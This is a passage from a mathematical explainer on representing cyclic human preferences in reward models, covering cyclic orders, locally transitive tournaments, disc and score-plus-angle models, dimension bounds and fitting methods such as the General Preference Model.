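The last line contradicts the assumption. Megiddo's other eight triples lead from [a, c, b] back to [a, b, c] in the same way. No two of the original triples conflict directly, and the contradiction appears only when someone tries to extend them to a cyclic order on all the elements.

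Ramassamy notes that every partial ranking extends to a full one, and that for a finite set a computer can find an extension in time proportional to the size of the input. Partial cyclic orders don't always extend to a full circle, and Galil and Megiddo (1977) proved in *Cyclic ordering is NP-complete* that deciding whether one does is NP-complete. A proposed circle is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always decides quickly whether one exists. Such a method would also give a quick way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check.

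Garcia-Colin and colleagues prove that a partial cyclic order can be extended to a complete one whenever the triples without a direction can be given directions that satisfy the same three axioms on their own. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the four-response example, [A, B, C] fits on a circle, so an extension exists, but the condition fails because any consistent way of directing the three triples that include D also forces a direction on A, B and C.

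### Most large random tournaments do not fit

Megiddo's 16 triples could not all be preference cycles, since [h, c, b] requires c to beat b, while another, [m, b, c], requires b to beat c. The hardness result also concerns partial cyclic orders in general, and those that come from tournaments may be easier to handle. Still, a counting argument shows that the cycles of a tournament can be impossible to place on one circle, and that they usually are when a large set of pairs is decided at random.

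Suppose a fair coin decides every pair, and we test one circle. For any three responses, only one of the eight equally likely outcomes is a cycle that runs against the circle, so each triple rules the circle out with probability 1/8.

Multiplying these probabilities requires triples with independent results, which means that no two of them may share a pair. When n leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 on division by 6, it is possible to choose n(n − 1)/6 triples, or about n²/6, that cover every pair exactly once. Mathematicians call this a Steiner triple system. The chance that the circle survives all of these triples is (7/8) to the power n(n − 1)/6. Since there are (n − 1)! circles to test,

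```
P(some circle holds every cycle) ≤ (n-1)! × (7/8)^(n(n-1)/6)
```

The factorial grows quickly, but the other factor eventually shrinks faster because its exponent grows with the square of n. The bound is about 2.5% with 193 responses and less than one in ten trillion with 201.

The problem probably begins with far fewer items, because the argument uses only one in every n − 2 of the available triples. It requires at least seven items, since every partial cyclic order on six or fewer extends to a full circle. InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine responses to a prompt, so a single annotation task is close to the safe range, but a reward model has to handle any response a language model might write. Real preferences are also far from coin flips and usually contain fewer cycles, so the bound does not estimate how often human preferences fail to fit on a circle. It does show that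 some collections of preference cycles cannot fit on one circle, even though any single cycle can.

### The half-turn rule

Even if a circle can represent all the cycles, choosing between two responses still requires a rule, and the simplest ones do not work well. For example, cutting the circle at a fixed point gives a ranking, which removes the cycles.

Another rule could compare what Ramassamy calls the content of an arc, the number of items on it. A would beat B if fewer responses lie on the arc forward from A to B than on the arc forward from B to A. With only A, B and C on the circle, this rule reproduces the loop. But if two new responses, X and Y, fall on the arc from A to B, that arc contains two responses and the arc from B to A contains only C. The rule then predicts that B beats A, although neither response has changed.

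Giving each response a definite position avoids this. Place every response at an angle on the circle and choose a forward direction. Under the half-turn rule, a response beats every response that lies less than half a turn ahead of it:

```
A beats B if 0° < (angle of B - angle of A) < 180°
```

If the difference is negative, we first add 360°. *Partition properties of the dense local order* (Laflamme, Nguyen Van Thé and Sauer, 2007) uses the same definition for a tournament whose items are points on a circle.

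The limit has to be half a turn. The two arcs between A and B add up to 360°, so exactly one of them is shorter than 180° unless A and B are directly opposite. With a smaller limit, some pairs would have no winner, and with a larger one, each response in some pairs would beat the other. Laflamme and colleagues avoid opposite pairs by using only points whose angles in radians can be written as fractions of whole numbers. Opposite points are π radians apart, and two such fractions can never differ by π.

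The half-turn rule also justifies reading preference cycles as directed triples. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each step moves forward by less than half a turn. The three steps together cover less than one and a half turns, and because they end where they began, they must cover exactly one. Every such cycle therefore goes once round the circle in the forward direction, so [A, B, C] holds. A tournament can obey the half-turn rule only if its cycles all fit on one circle, but some tournaments whose cycles fit still break the rule. Mathematicians call tournaments that obey the rule locally transitive.

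### One cyclic order, many sets of choices

The half-turn rule uses the angles themselves, and the cyclic order does not determine them. In each row below, the responses appear in the same order around the circle, A then B then C:

| Angle of A | Angle of B | Angle of C | Predicted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 120° | 240° | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| 0° | 60° | 120° | Ranking A, B, C |
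| 0° | 240° | 300° | Ranking B, C, A |
| 0° | 60° | 300° | Ranking C, A, B |

When all three gaps are smaller than half a turn, the choices form a cycle. When one gap is larger than half a turn, all three responses lie within half of the circle, and the rule gives the ranking you would get by cutting the circle at that gap. The reverse cyclic order allows the other four of the eight possible sets of choices, so knowing the cyclic order of three responses excludes only half of them.

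If no two responses are directly opposite each other on the circle, n responses in a given cyclic order allow 2^(n−1) sets of choices. To count them, we can fix A and suppose that the next k responses lie within half a turn ahead of it, while the other n − 1 − k lie further round. We then move each of those n − 1 − k responses to the point directly opposite, so that all n − 1 lie in the same half of the circle. Each group keeps its own order, but the two can interleave in any way, and each interleaving gives a different set of choices. There are as many interleavings as ways to pick k places out of n − 1, and adding these up over all k gives 2^(n−1). The same cyclic order therefore allows 8 sets of choices for four responses and 512 for ten.

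Raters could produce half-turn preferences without thinking about circles. Suppose their rankings all follow the same circular order, but each rater starts from a random point on the circle. If B lies θ degrees ahead of A, a rater ranks B first only when the starting point falls on the arc running forward from A to B, so A wins with probability 1 − θ/360. This probability is more than half exactly when θ is less than 180. With gaps of 120°, A wins two-thirds of the time, which matches the original three groups.

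*Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) proves that three raters, each with a consistent ranking, are enough to produce any locally transitive tournament by majority vote. When the tournament contains a cycle, one of the three rankings in the construction comes from cutting the circle at a single point and reading the responses off in order.

The random-cut model also predicts the size of each majority, which the half-turn rule alone does not. Its votes are most one-sided for responses close together on the circle and nearly even for responses on opposite sides. A different model could predict the same winners but give close neighbours small majorities. A reward model that predicts choice probabilities therefore needs both the angles and a formula for turning them into log-odds. No published reward model appears to fit a cyclic order directly. The nearest ones place responses at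 angles in a plane, and any cyclic order is a by-product of those positions.

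## Which patterns of preference fit on a circle?

The half-turn rule turns any set of angles into a tournament, but many tournaments cannot be produced this way. You can tell which ones can from their pairwise results, without searching for the angles.

### Locally transitive tournaments

A locally transitive tournament is usually defined, without using angles, as one in which, for every response X, there are no cycles among the responses that X beats or among those that beat X.

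Every tournament that obeys the half-turn rule has this property. The responses that X beats all lie in the half-turn ahead of it. Any two of them are less than 180° apart, so the one nearer to X beats the other, and they form a ranking. The responses in the half-turn behind X also form a ranking, for the same reason.

Rajkumar, Veerathu and Mir (2021) prove the converse in *A Theory of Tournament Representations*. Their proof moves points across the circle. Moving a response to the opposite point reverses all its results, because every response that was ahead of it is now behind it, and vice versa. Moving a group of responses this way reverses the results between the group and the rest, but leaves those within the group unchanged.

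To see how this produces angles, take the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and add a response E that loses to A and B but beats C. Pick A, which beats B and E, and reverse every result between {B, E} and {A, C}. The new results form a ranking, C, B, E, A. A ranking fits easily into half a circle, and moving B and E to the opposite side then restores the original results:

| Response | Angle in the ranking | Final angle |
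|---|---|---|
| C | 0° | 0° |
| B | 45° | 225° |
| E | 90° | 270° |
| A | 135° | 135° |

The half-turn rule now gives all six original results. For instance, C beats A, which lies 135° ahead of it, and loses to E, which lies 90° behind it.

The method works for any locally transitive tournament. Neither group contains a cycle, so every cycle of three responses has members in both groups, and reversing the two results between the groups breaks it. The reversal could create a new cycle only from three responses that form a ranking, with the middle one in a different group from the other two. In that case, one of the three would already beat, or lose to, every member of a cycle formed by the other two and the response picked at the start, which local transitivity rules out.

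To find the circular order, start with any response X, followed by the responses it beats and then the responses that beat it, with each group ranked so that every response beats those after it. The tournament is locally transitive if each response beats exactly the run of responses that follows it on the resulting circle. This check is quick when all pairs have been compared, but completing a partial cyclic order can be very hard. Rajkumar and colleagues also show that, for locally transitive tournaments, cutting the circle at the right point gives a ranking that contradicts as few results as possible. Finding such a ranking is NP-hard for tournaments in general.

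### From angles to log-odds

The theorem has an algebraic form that connects it to reward models. Swapping two responses flips the sign of their log-odds, so a table of log-odds is skew-symmetric. The rank of a table is the smallest number of rows from which you can build all the others by scaling and adding. Rajkumar and colleagues prove that a tournament is locally transitive exactly when some skew-symmetric table of rank 2 has a positive entry wherever the row's response beats the column's.

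In a table of rank 2, each response X has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which we can treat as a point in a plane. The entry for X over Y is

```
x₁y₂ - x₂y₁ = length of X × length of Y × sin(angle of Y - angle of X)
```

The sine is positive when Y lies less than half a turn ahead of X, so the sign of the entry follows the half-turn rule. The lengths affect only the entry's size. A disc model uses this formula for the log-odds of preferring X to Y.

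The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the disc model. If X has the coordinates (r(X), 1), the formula gives r(X) − r(Y). All the points then lie on a straight line that misses the centre, so they fit within half a circle and cannot form a cycle. The disc model can also represent loops like the one among A, B and C.

### Why a cycle rules out a clear loser

If A, B and C form a cycle on a circle, a response that loses to all three cannot be added to it. Each step of the cycle covers less than half a turn, so any line through the centre has at least one of the three on each side. The three therefore can't all lie on the side that beats the new response.

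Wherever D sits on the circle, the line through D and the centre separates the responses D beats from those it loses to. Leaving ties aside, D therefore beats at least one of A, B and C and loses to at least one. D cannot lose to all three, so the four-response example does not fit on a circle.

A dominated cycle is a preference cycle of three responses plus a fourth response that beats all three or loses to all three. As *Quasi-Carousel Tournaments* observes, a tournament is locally transitive if and only if it contains no dominated cycle. Checking every set of four responses is therefore enough to decide whether the tournament fits on a circle.

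This is a serious limitation for reward models, because language models sometimes write plainly bad responses, such as gibberish or answers to a different question. Raters' preferences among three good answers may form a cycle even though the raters agree that gibberish is worse than all three. A disc model that reproduces the cycle must predict that most raters prefer the gibberish to at least one of the good answers, or are evenly split between the two. It also cannot represent a response that beats all three answers in the cycle.

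In a disc model without ties, either the responses form a plain ranking or every response belongs to a cycle. If there is a cycle, any response D outside it beats some of its members and loses to others. So D must beat some member that in turn beats a member D loses to, and those two form a new cycle with D. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* proves the equivalent result that a locally transitive tournament either is a ranking or lets you get from any item to any other by following wins.

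### The same obstruction in log-odds

The algebra also gives an exact test for disc models, much as the cycle sum does for Bradley-Terry. Write L(X,Y) for the log-odds of preferring X to Y. For any four points in a plane,

```
L(B,C) × L(A,D) + L(C,A) × L(B,D) + L(A,B) × L(C,D) = 0
```

In a dominated cycle, L(A,B), L(B,C) and L(C,A) have the same sign, and so do D's three log-odds. The three products therefore share a sign and cannot add up to zero. In the four-response example, the sum is 3 × 0.693 × 2 = 4.16. A disc model can exactly reproduce a complete table of log-odds if and only if this sum is zero for every set of four responses.

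Passing the half-turn test therefore doesn't guarantee that a disc model can match the probabilities exactly. Any table for three responses has rank 2 or less, so a disc model can exactly reproduce the earlier ranking with three probabilities of 0.6, which Bradley-Terry could not. But if a fourth response is added to that ranking and every probability is still 0.6, the sum is 0.164, so no disc model fits exactly.

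A disc model cannot fit all six comparisons among A, B, C and D. It could keep the loop and put D at the centre, where its length is zero and it ties with everything. That would get D's three comparisons badly wrong and add 0.164 nats per comparison to the loss, averaged over the six pairs. Placing D correctly and treating A, B and C as equal, as Bradley-Terry does, would add only 0.028 nats. Of these two options, training would favour the second, so a disc model can miss a real cycle because the data also contain a bad response.

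### How many tournaments fit?

Four labelled responses make six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible tournaments:

| Pattern | Number | Wins per response | Fits on a circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 24 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Two overlapping cycles | 24 | 2, 2, 1, 1 | Yes |
| Dominated cycle | 16 | 3, 1, 1, 1 or 2, 2, 2, 0 | No |

There are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 tournaments with a dominated cycle, because any of the four responses can be outside the cycle, the cycle can run in either direction, and the outside response can either beat all three others or lose to all three. The remaining 24 tournaments have the same pattern as the example with E.

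*Extremal number of arborescences* (2024) gives another way to tell them apart, using the determinant of a table with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on the diagonal. The determinant is 9 for a dominated cycle and 1 for every other tournament on four items. This is because the determinant is the square of the sum of three products above. Each product is 1 or −1, so the sum is 3 or −3 if they all share a sign, and 1 or −1 otherwise.

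With more responses, the share of tournaments that fit falls quickly. There are (n − 1)! circular orders of n responses, and each allows 2^(n−1) sets of choices under the half-turn rule. No tournament fits two different circular orders, because its results determine the order, so we can multiply the two numbers:

| Responses | Possible tournaments | Locally transitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
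| 4 | 64 | 48 | 75% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 384 | 37.5% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 46,080 | 2.2% |
| 9 | 68,719,476,736 | 10,321,920 | 0.015% |

Real preferences fit on a circle far more often than random ones. Rajkumar and colleagues tested 114 tournaments from PrefLib, an online library of preference data on subjects such as election candidates, sushi and cars. The tournaments had 5 to 23 items each, and 76 were locally transitive. This is not strong evidence for circular preferences, because every plain ranking is also locally transitive and Rajkumar and colleagues do not count rankings separately.

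The other 38, a third of these real tournaments, must each contain at least one dominated cycle, the pattern that a circle cannot represent. But a single dominated cycle is enough to fail the test, and a tournament with 23 items has 8,855 sets of four items in which one could occur. The result therefore does not show that dominated cycles are common within a tournament.

### Adding a score to the angle

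The circle fails on the four-response example because it has no way to put D below the loop. A score can do that. A score-plus-angle model adds a difference of scores to the disc-model term:

```
log-odds of X over Y = r(X) - r(Y)
                       + length of X × length of Y × sin(angle of Y - angle of X)
```

Give A, B and C a score of 2 each and place them at 0°, 120° and 240°, all with length 0.895. Give D a score of 0 and put it at the centre, with length 0. Then

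```
A over B:  (2 - 2) + 0.895 × 0.895 × sin 120° = 0.693
A over D:  (2 - 0) + 0.895 × 0 = 2
```

Each step is 120°, so the calculation for B over C and C over A is the same as for A over B. B and C also beat D with log-odds of 2. The model reproduces the whole table exactly. It serves the same purpose as the Hodge decomposition, except that the cyclic part has to come from points in a plane.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward model of this type. It gives every response the same length in the cyclic part, so D could not sit at the centre. With a common length of 0.895 and D at 60°, the log-odds of preferring A, B and C to D would be 2.69, 1.31 and 2. All three would still beat D, but with probabilities of 94%, 79% and 88%, instead of 88% each with D at the centre. D is sure to be less preferred than all three, whatever its angle, only if the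 gap in scores is larger than the largest possible angle term, which is 0.8 here. The model also keeps scores within a fixed range, so that range has to be wide enough to allow such a gap.

A model with a score can also represent several loops at different levels. In the earlier food example, people's preferences might form a loop within each group of foods, while every food in the second group is preferred to every food in the first. A score-plus-angle model can place both groups at the same three angles and give the second group a higher score. A disc model cannot represent this, because each food in the first group loses to all three foods in the second group's loop.

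### Do more planes solve the problem?

Instead of adding a score, we could give each response a point in each of several planes and add up the disc-model terms. With d planes, each response has 2d coordinates. Huang and colleagues claim that representing a cycle together with a response that beats all its members requires more than one plane, and that no fixed number of planes is enough for every such cycle.

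The first claim is correct, and their construction shows that two planes are enough. In the first plane, the members of the cycle are evenly spaced around a circle, with the dominant response at the centre. In the second, the members are all at one point, with the dominant response a quarter of a turn behind it. The members tie with one another in the second plane, so only the first affects the results among them. The dominant response ties with every member in the first plane and beats them all in the second.

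The argument for the second claim has a gap. Huang and colleagues place the members of a cycle at evenly spaced angles and use the same angles in every plane. The terms for any other response then add up to a single sine wave, which is positive on one half of the circle and negative on the other. If the cycle has enough members, at least one lies in the negative half, so the other response cannot beat them all.

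This placement does not work, but the paper's own two-plane construction is a counterexample to the claim that no placement works. It handles a cycle of any length and can give the same log-odds among the members. With identical points of length 1 in d planes, the log-odds are d times the sine of the angle. A single plane gives the same values if every point has length √d, which leaves the second plane free for the dominant response.

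Huang and colleagues also point out that their score-plus-angle model is a constrained disc model in a higher dimension, which conflicts with the second claim. Bradley-Terry is a disc model with its points on a line, so a score takes the place of one plane. Two planes can therefore represent anything that a score and one plane can.

A separate score may therefore make preferences easier to learn, but it doesn't let the model represent any that two planes can't. One score and one plane use three numbers per response, while two planes use four. With a score, the model can also learn directly that one response is better than all the others, without having to find the right arrangement of points. Whether this helps in practice has to be tested.

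### How many dimensions can a tournament need?

The argument above specifies only that each member of a cycle beats the next. If we also specify the result of every other pair, no fixed number of planes is enough for all tournaments, and adding a score does little to help.

Rajkumar and colleagues prove, by ruling out every case, that two planes cannot represent a particular tournament of 12 responses. Eleven of the responses each beat five of the other ten, and any two of these eleven both beat exactly two of the same opponents. The twelfth response beats all eleven.

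A score and one plane therefore cannot represent the eleven balanced responses, even without the twelfth. If they could, we could add the twelfth by giving it a very high score and putting it at the centre of the plane. Since a score counts as one plane, this would represent all twelve with two planes, which is impossible. Rajkumar and colleagues suspect that two planes also cannot represent a similar example with only eight responses, but they haven't proved it.

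They also give an upper limit on the number of planes any particular tournament needs. A ranking in one plane gets a result wrong whenever a response beats something ranked above it. Each such response needs at most one extra plane, which corrects all its wrong results at once. If there are μ of these responses, μ + 1 planes, or 2(μ + 1) dimensions, are enough. We can reduce μ by choosing a better ranking and by first moving groups of responses across the circle, which needs no extra planes. For a dominated cycle the smallest possible μ is 1, so two planes are enough, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' construction.

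For the PrefLib tournaments that were not locally transitive and had at most nine items, this limit was always two or three planes. One plane is not enough for these tournaments, so each needs two or three. Real preferences may therefore need only a few extra dimensions.

Rajkumar and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, representing a tournament on n items takes at least √n dimensions. A counting argument shows that, for large n, the number of dimensions needed must grow in proportion to n. The argument uses sign rank. *Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) defines the sign rank of a table of plus and minus signs as the lowest rank of any table of numbers with those signs.

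Split n responses into two equal groups of N = n/2. The results between the groups form an N × N table of signs, and these can take any of 2^(N²) patterns. According to *Widths and rigidity* (2022), at most

```
(4eN/r)^(2rN)
```

of these patterns have sign rank r or less, where e is about 2.718. If r dimensions can represent every tournament, this number must be at least 2^(N²). That requires r to be at least about 0.068N, or roughly n/30. No tournament needs more than n dimensions, because a table with n rows has rank at most n. The number of dimensions needed in the worst case is therefore proportional to the number of responses.

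For 10,000 responses, the square-root bound gives at least 100 dimensions and the counting bound at least about 340. The counting argument proves that tournaments that need this many dimensions exist, but it doesn't identify one. In 2015, Alon and colleagues noted that nobody knew of a specific N × N table whose sign rank was much larger than √N, even though this is true of most tables.

These limits also apply to score-plus-angle models, because a score counts as only one extra plane. Adding a score lets these models represent a cycle with a clear winner or loser, but a fixed number of planes still cannot represent every possible pattern of preferences.

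## How can positions on a circle be learned from comparisons?

A disc model predicts choices from positions, but raters supply only choices, so a developer has to infer the positions from them. If raters have compared every pair and every majority is right, sorting is enough. If the votes are noisy, the developer needs a statistical fit. The problem is harder still for a reward model, which must place responses that nobody has compared.

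### Complete comparisons without errors

Suppose we know the winner of every pair. The following procedure works like the earlier one, but moves the responses that beat the first pick instead of those that lose to it. It finds suitable angles whenever they exist:

1. Pick any response as the pivot.
2. Move every response that beats the pivot to the opposite point of the circle. This reverses its results against the responses that stay put.
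3. Check whether the new results form a ranking. If they do, spread the responses over half a circle in that order. If they don't, no set of angles fits.
4. Move the responses from step 2 back to the other side.

Take the loop among A, B and C again, together with E, which loses to A and B but beats C. With A as the pivot, only C moves. It then loses to A and beats B and E, so the ranking is A, C, B, E:

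| Response | Angle in the ranking | Final angle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 0° |
| C | 45° | 225° |
| B | 90° | 90° |
| E | 135° | 135° |

These angles differ from the earlier ones for the same four responses, but the order around the circle and all six results are the same.

Adding D, which loses to all three, makes the check fail. After C moves, C beats B, B still beats D, and D beats C, so C, B and D form a loop.

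Quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, finds the circular order directly. It picks a pivot, puts the responses that beat it on one side and the responses it beats on the other, and then sorts each side the same way. When preferences contain loops, the output usually depends on which pivots are chosen. On a circle, the responses on each side of the first pivot contain no loops, so later pivots don't affect the output. Rajkumar and colleagues show that changing the first pivot only rotates the list. In the example, starting with A gives C, A, B, E, and starting with C gives B, E, C, A.

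If we know that the responses fit on a circle, we can skip many comparisons. Ten responses make 45 pairs. Comparing the pivot with the other nine shows which ones to move, and a good sorting method can rank those nine with at most 19 more comparisons, for a total of 28. For 1,000 responses, we need about 10,000 comparisons instead of 499,500. But the skipped pairs are the ones that could have shown that the responses don't fit on a circle.

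### When some majorities are wrong

A single wrong result usually makes the procedure fail. Suppose there are ten responses, each with a line running through it and the centre of the circle. If two responses' lines are next to each other, reversing their result is harmless, because moving one response slightly past the other's line would have the same effect. Only 10 of the 45 pairs have neighbouring lines. A wrong result for any of the other 35 creates a dominated cycle, and the check fails.

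Voting noise is most likely to affect pairs where errors are harmless. In a disc model, the log-odds depend on the sine of the angle between two responses, which is small when the lines through each response and the centre are close together. Votes on these pairs are nearly even, so their outcomes are the easiest to get wrong.

The majority vote often picks the wrong item when each pair has few votes. If two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, a single vote is wrong a third of the time, and the majority of three votes is wrong 26% of the time. It takes 23 votes to bring the error rate below 5%. A method that uses the vote shares, and not only the winners, gets more information from the same data.

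### Fitting angles to vote shares

The simplest disc model gives every response the same length, so that all of them lie on one circle. The log-odds are then

```
log-odds of X over Y = λ × sin(angle of Y - angle of X)
```

where λ is the square of the common length. It sets the largest log-odds the model can predict, which occur when Y is a quarter turn ahead of X.

The model fits the two-thirds loop exactly with A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240°. Each step has a sine of 0.866, and the log-odds should be 0.693, so λ = 0.693 / 0.866 = 0.80. The model also fits the earlier ranking in which all three probabilities were 0.6, with the responses at 0°, 60° and 120° and λ = 0.47.

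We could guess the angles here because of the symmetry. In general, we can calculate them from the eigenvectors of the table of log-odds. An eigenvector is a list of numbers for which multiplying by the table is the same as multiplying by a constant, called the eigenvalue. For a skew-symmetric table, the nonzero eigenvalues are imaginary and come in pairs of opposite sign. The entries of their eigenvectors are complex numbers, which we can draw as points in a plane.

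Without D, the log-odds table for A, B and C has the eigenvalues 0, 1.20i and −1.20i. The eigenvector for 1.20i has three points of equal length at 0°, 120° and 240°. To check A's row, which is 0, 0.693 and −0.693, put A at the number 1. The difference between the points for B and C is then 1.732i, so

```
0.693 × (B - C) = 0.693 × 1.732i = 1.20i = 1.20i × A
```

The other two rows work the same way. The angles of the eigenvector's entries, called phases, are therefore the angles of the responses. The eigenvector for −1.20i is the mirror image, with the loop running backwards. Scaling the points until their squared lengths add up to twice the size of the eigenvalue gives their lengths. Here the sum is 2.40, so each squared length is 0.80, which matches λ.

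Huang and colleagues give this decomposition for any number of responses. Each pair of eigenvalues corresponds to one plane, and adding up all the planes reproduces the table exactly. Keeping only the largest pair gives the single plane with the smallest total squared error in the log-odds.

The table with all four responses has eigenvalues ±3.46i and ±1.20i. The larger pair puts A, B and C at the same angle and D a quarter turn ahead, so a single plane does not show the loop among A, B and C. Subtracting the score part of the Hodge decomposition first solves this problem. The remaining table has only the pair ±1.20i, which places A, B and C 120° apart and D at the centre. Averaging rows and then finding an eigenvector therefore gives the exact score-plus-angle fit from earlier without trial and error.

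This is called the spectral method, and it needs an estimate for every pair. Unanimous votes give infinite log-odds, but adding half a vote to each side avoids this. The method also gives a pair with five votes the same weight as a pair with 500.

Noise matters less as the number of responses grows. With ten votes per pair, each estimated log-odds is typically off by about 0.65. In a large table, noise of this size alone produces eigenvalues up to about 1.3√n for n responses. A true circle with λ = 0.80 and evenly spaced responses produces an eigenvalue of 0.4n. For ten responses, both values are about 4, so the circle would be hard to detect. For 40 responses, the circle's eigenvalue is 16 and the noise reaches only about 8, so the circle stands out.

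### Why gradient descent can get stuck

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. This works reliably if every response has its own Bradley-Terry score, because the loss is then convex, meaning that every downhill path leads to the best fit. The sine makes the loss for angles non-convex, so gradient descent can end at a worse fit.

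The two-thirds loop shows how. Hold λ at 0.80 and start with A, B and C at 0°, 30° and 60°. The correct angles are 120° apart, so C needs to move forward. Two pairs act on C:

| Pair | Predicted share | True share | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over C | 60% | 67% | 0.047 forward |
| A over C | 67% | 33% | 0.133 backward |

Each push is λ times the cosine of the angle between the two responses, times the error in the predicted share. The backward push is nearly three times as strong. To make C beat A, training would have to move C more than 180° ahead of A, but the first steps in that direction make the prediction for A and C worse. The three responses instead converge to one angle. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, as a fitted Bradley-Terry score does, and any small change increases the loss.

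When the starting angles are evenly spaced, gaps below about 43° collapse and larger ones grow to 120°. This could matter for reward models, because a network may well start by giving similar positions to all the answers to a prompt.

Letting the lengths vary removes this trap. A small triangle around the centre of the plane predicts the right winner in all three comparisons, so the loss falls from the first step. Adding a second plane with the same scale also removes the trap, even if each response's total length stays fixed. Extra planes may therefore make training easier even when one plane could represent the preferences. Trying several random starting points, or starting from the spectral solution, can also help.

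### Forerunners in statistics

Statisticians and computer scientists fitted models of this kind long before anyone applied them to language models. According to *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017), David Causeur and François Husson were the first to extend Bradley-Terry beyond a single number per item, giving each item two numbers in 2005.

In 2016, Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced the blade-chest model for games and other contests. Each player has a blade vector for attack and a chest vector for defence. In one version, the log-odds are

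```
log-odds of X over Y = (blade of X · chest of Y) - (blade of Y · chest of X)
```

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If each vector has just one entry, this is the disc model, with the blade and the chest as a player's two coordinates. With d entries, it is the sum of d disc models.

Duan and colleagues added a term for each player's own strength, an early example of combining a score with a cyclic part. Their model calculates both parts from one vector per player and learns a table that describes how the vectors interact. This table must be skew-symmetric, which is awkward to enforce during training. They therefore trained an unrestricted table and subtracted its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped. The result is always skew-symmetric, so ordinary gradient descent works.

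In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues split games between agents into transitive and cyclic parts. Zhang and colleagues prove that enough planes can represent any table of log-odds, and they credit Balduzzi and colleagues with similar results.

All these models learn a separate position for each player, which works when the same players meet repeatedly. A reward model constantly receives new responses, so it has to calculate each response's position from the text.

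### The General Preference Model

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues does this by replacing the last layer of a scalar reward model. It compares two responses, X and Y, as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and X, and separately the prompt and Y.
2. An embedding head, a small added layer, turns the model's internal state at the end of each response into a list of 2k numbers. These are the coordinates of a point in each of k planes.
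3. The model rescales each list so that its total length across all planes is 1.
4. A second added layer, the scale gate, reads only the prompt and produces a scale of zero or more for each plane.
5. A fixed skew-symmetric operator combines the two lists into the log-odds.

The operator turns each of X's points by 90° before taking the dot product with Y's. An ordinary dot product measures similarity and is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which response wins. After the quarter turn, swapping X and Y flips the sign. The full formula is

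```
log-odds of X over Y = (1/β) × sum over planes of [ scale × (x₁y₂ - x₂y₁) ]
```

Zhang and colleagues chose β = 0.1 by testing different values on held-out data. The paper writes the operator in two orientations, but the choice between them only changes which direction around the circle counts as forward.

With a single plane, every response has length 1 and all responses to a prompt share one scale. This is exactly the equal-length disc model, with λ equal to the scale divided by β. To represent the two-thirds loop, the gate would need to produce a scale of 0.08. λ can vary between prompts, so the model can make the cyclic effect strong for some prompts and switch it off for others. But switching it off makes every response tie, because the single-plane model has no separate score.

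Training minimises the same kind of loss used to fit a Bradley-Terry model. If the data contain vote shares, the loss weights each possible choice by its share of the votes. Zhang and colleagues also give a version that minimises squared errors in the log-odds directly, as the spectral method does.

One suggestion is that the planes could come to represent different qualities, such as correctness or style, with the gate setting how much each one matters for a prompt. But the training data doesn't label the planes, and different sets of planes can give identical predictions.

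Reading each response separately takes much less computation than reading responses in pairs. Some earlier preference models read both responses together and predict the winner. They can represent any pattern of preferences, but they need one pass through the language model for each pair, which means 4,950 passes for 100 responses. The General Preference Model needs only 100 passes, followed by simple arithmetic for each pair. Models that read both responses together can also predict a different winner when the two swap places in the input, which the General Preference Model's skew-symmetric operator prevents.

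### When does the model include Bradley-Terry?

Zhang and colleagues present Bradley-Terry as a special case with one plane. As before, this puts the points on a straight line, at different distances from the centre. Step 3 moves them all to distance 1, so the model no longer matches Bradley-Terry exactly. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 0.693 each. Bradley-Terry predicts log-odds of 1.386 for A over C, or an 80% chance that A wins. On a circle, the angles from A to B and from B to C must have the same sine, and for a ranking the angles themselves must be equal. The log-odds of A over C are then 1.386 times the cosine of that angle, so they are always less than 1.386.

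A small arc comes close. With gaps of 10° and λ = 3.99, A beats C 79.7% of the time. Smaller gaps come closer but require a larger λ.

With two or more planes, Bradley-Terry is again an exact special case, even with the length fixed at 1. Each response sits at (r, c) in the first plane, where r is its score and c is a constant. The second plane makes up the missing length. Every response points in the same direction there, so the angle between any two is zero and the plane adds nothing to the log-odds. The scores must stay within a limited range, but the first plane's scale can stretch that range as far as necessary.

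### Adding a separate score

The score-plus-angle model of Huang and colleagues, which they call the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, adds a third layer to the same language model. One layer produces an ordinary score, one produces the positions, and one reads the prompt and sets the scale of each plane. The model combines them as

```
log-odds of X over Y = C₁ × (r(X) - r(Y)) + C₂ × (angle term)
```

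where C₁ and C₂ are fixed weights. In the experiments, Huang and colleagues divide the plain sum of the two parts by 0.1, so both weights are in effect 10. The model still reads each response only once.

The score layer clips its output to the range from −δ to δ. This keeps extreme scores from destabilising training, but two responses that would score above δ get the same score, however different they are. A hard clip also blocks the training signal for any score past the limit, so a comparison cannot directly correct that score.

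The gate affects only the angle term. If the gate is zero for a prompt, the model becomes Bradley-Terry with bounded scores. The model can therefore use a plain ranking for some prompts and a partly circular pattern for others.

Even when a model has both a score and an angle term, the score may not contain all of the ranking. In the Hodge decomposition, a response's cyclic terms against all the others add up to zero. The angle term has this property only if the positions average out to the centre of the plane. In a trained model with one plane, Huang and colleagues found an average position of about (0.13, −0.51), which is 0.53 from the centre of a circle of radius 1. They acknowledge that the angle term may contain some of the ranking.

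A simple calculation can separate the two parts after training. Write v × w for v₁w₂ − v₂w₁, and let m be the average position of the responses to a prompt. Then

```
v × w = (v - m) × (w - m) + [ (v × m) - (w × m) ]
```

The bracketed term is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, so it belongs in the score. Moving it there leaves positions that average to the centre. This doesn't change any predictions, but if the term stays in the angle term, the size of the angle term can overstate how cyclic the preferences are.

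### Which data can determine the angles?

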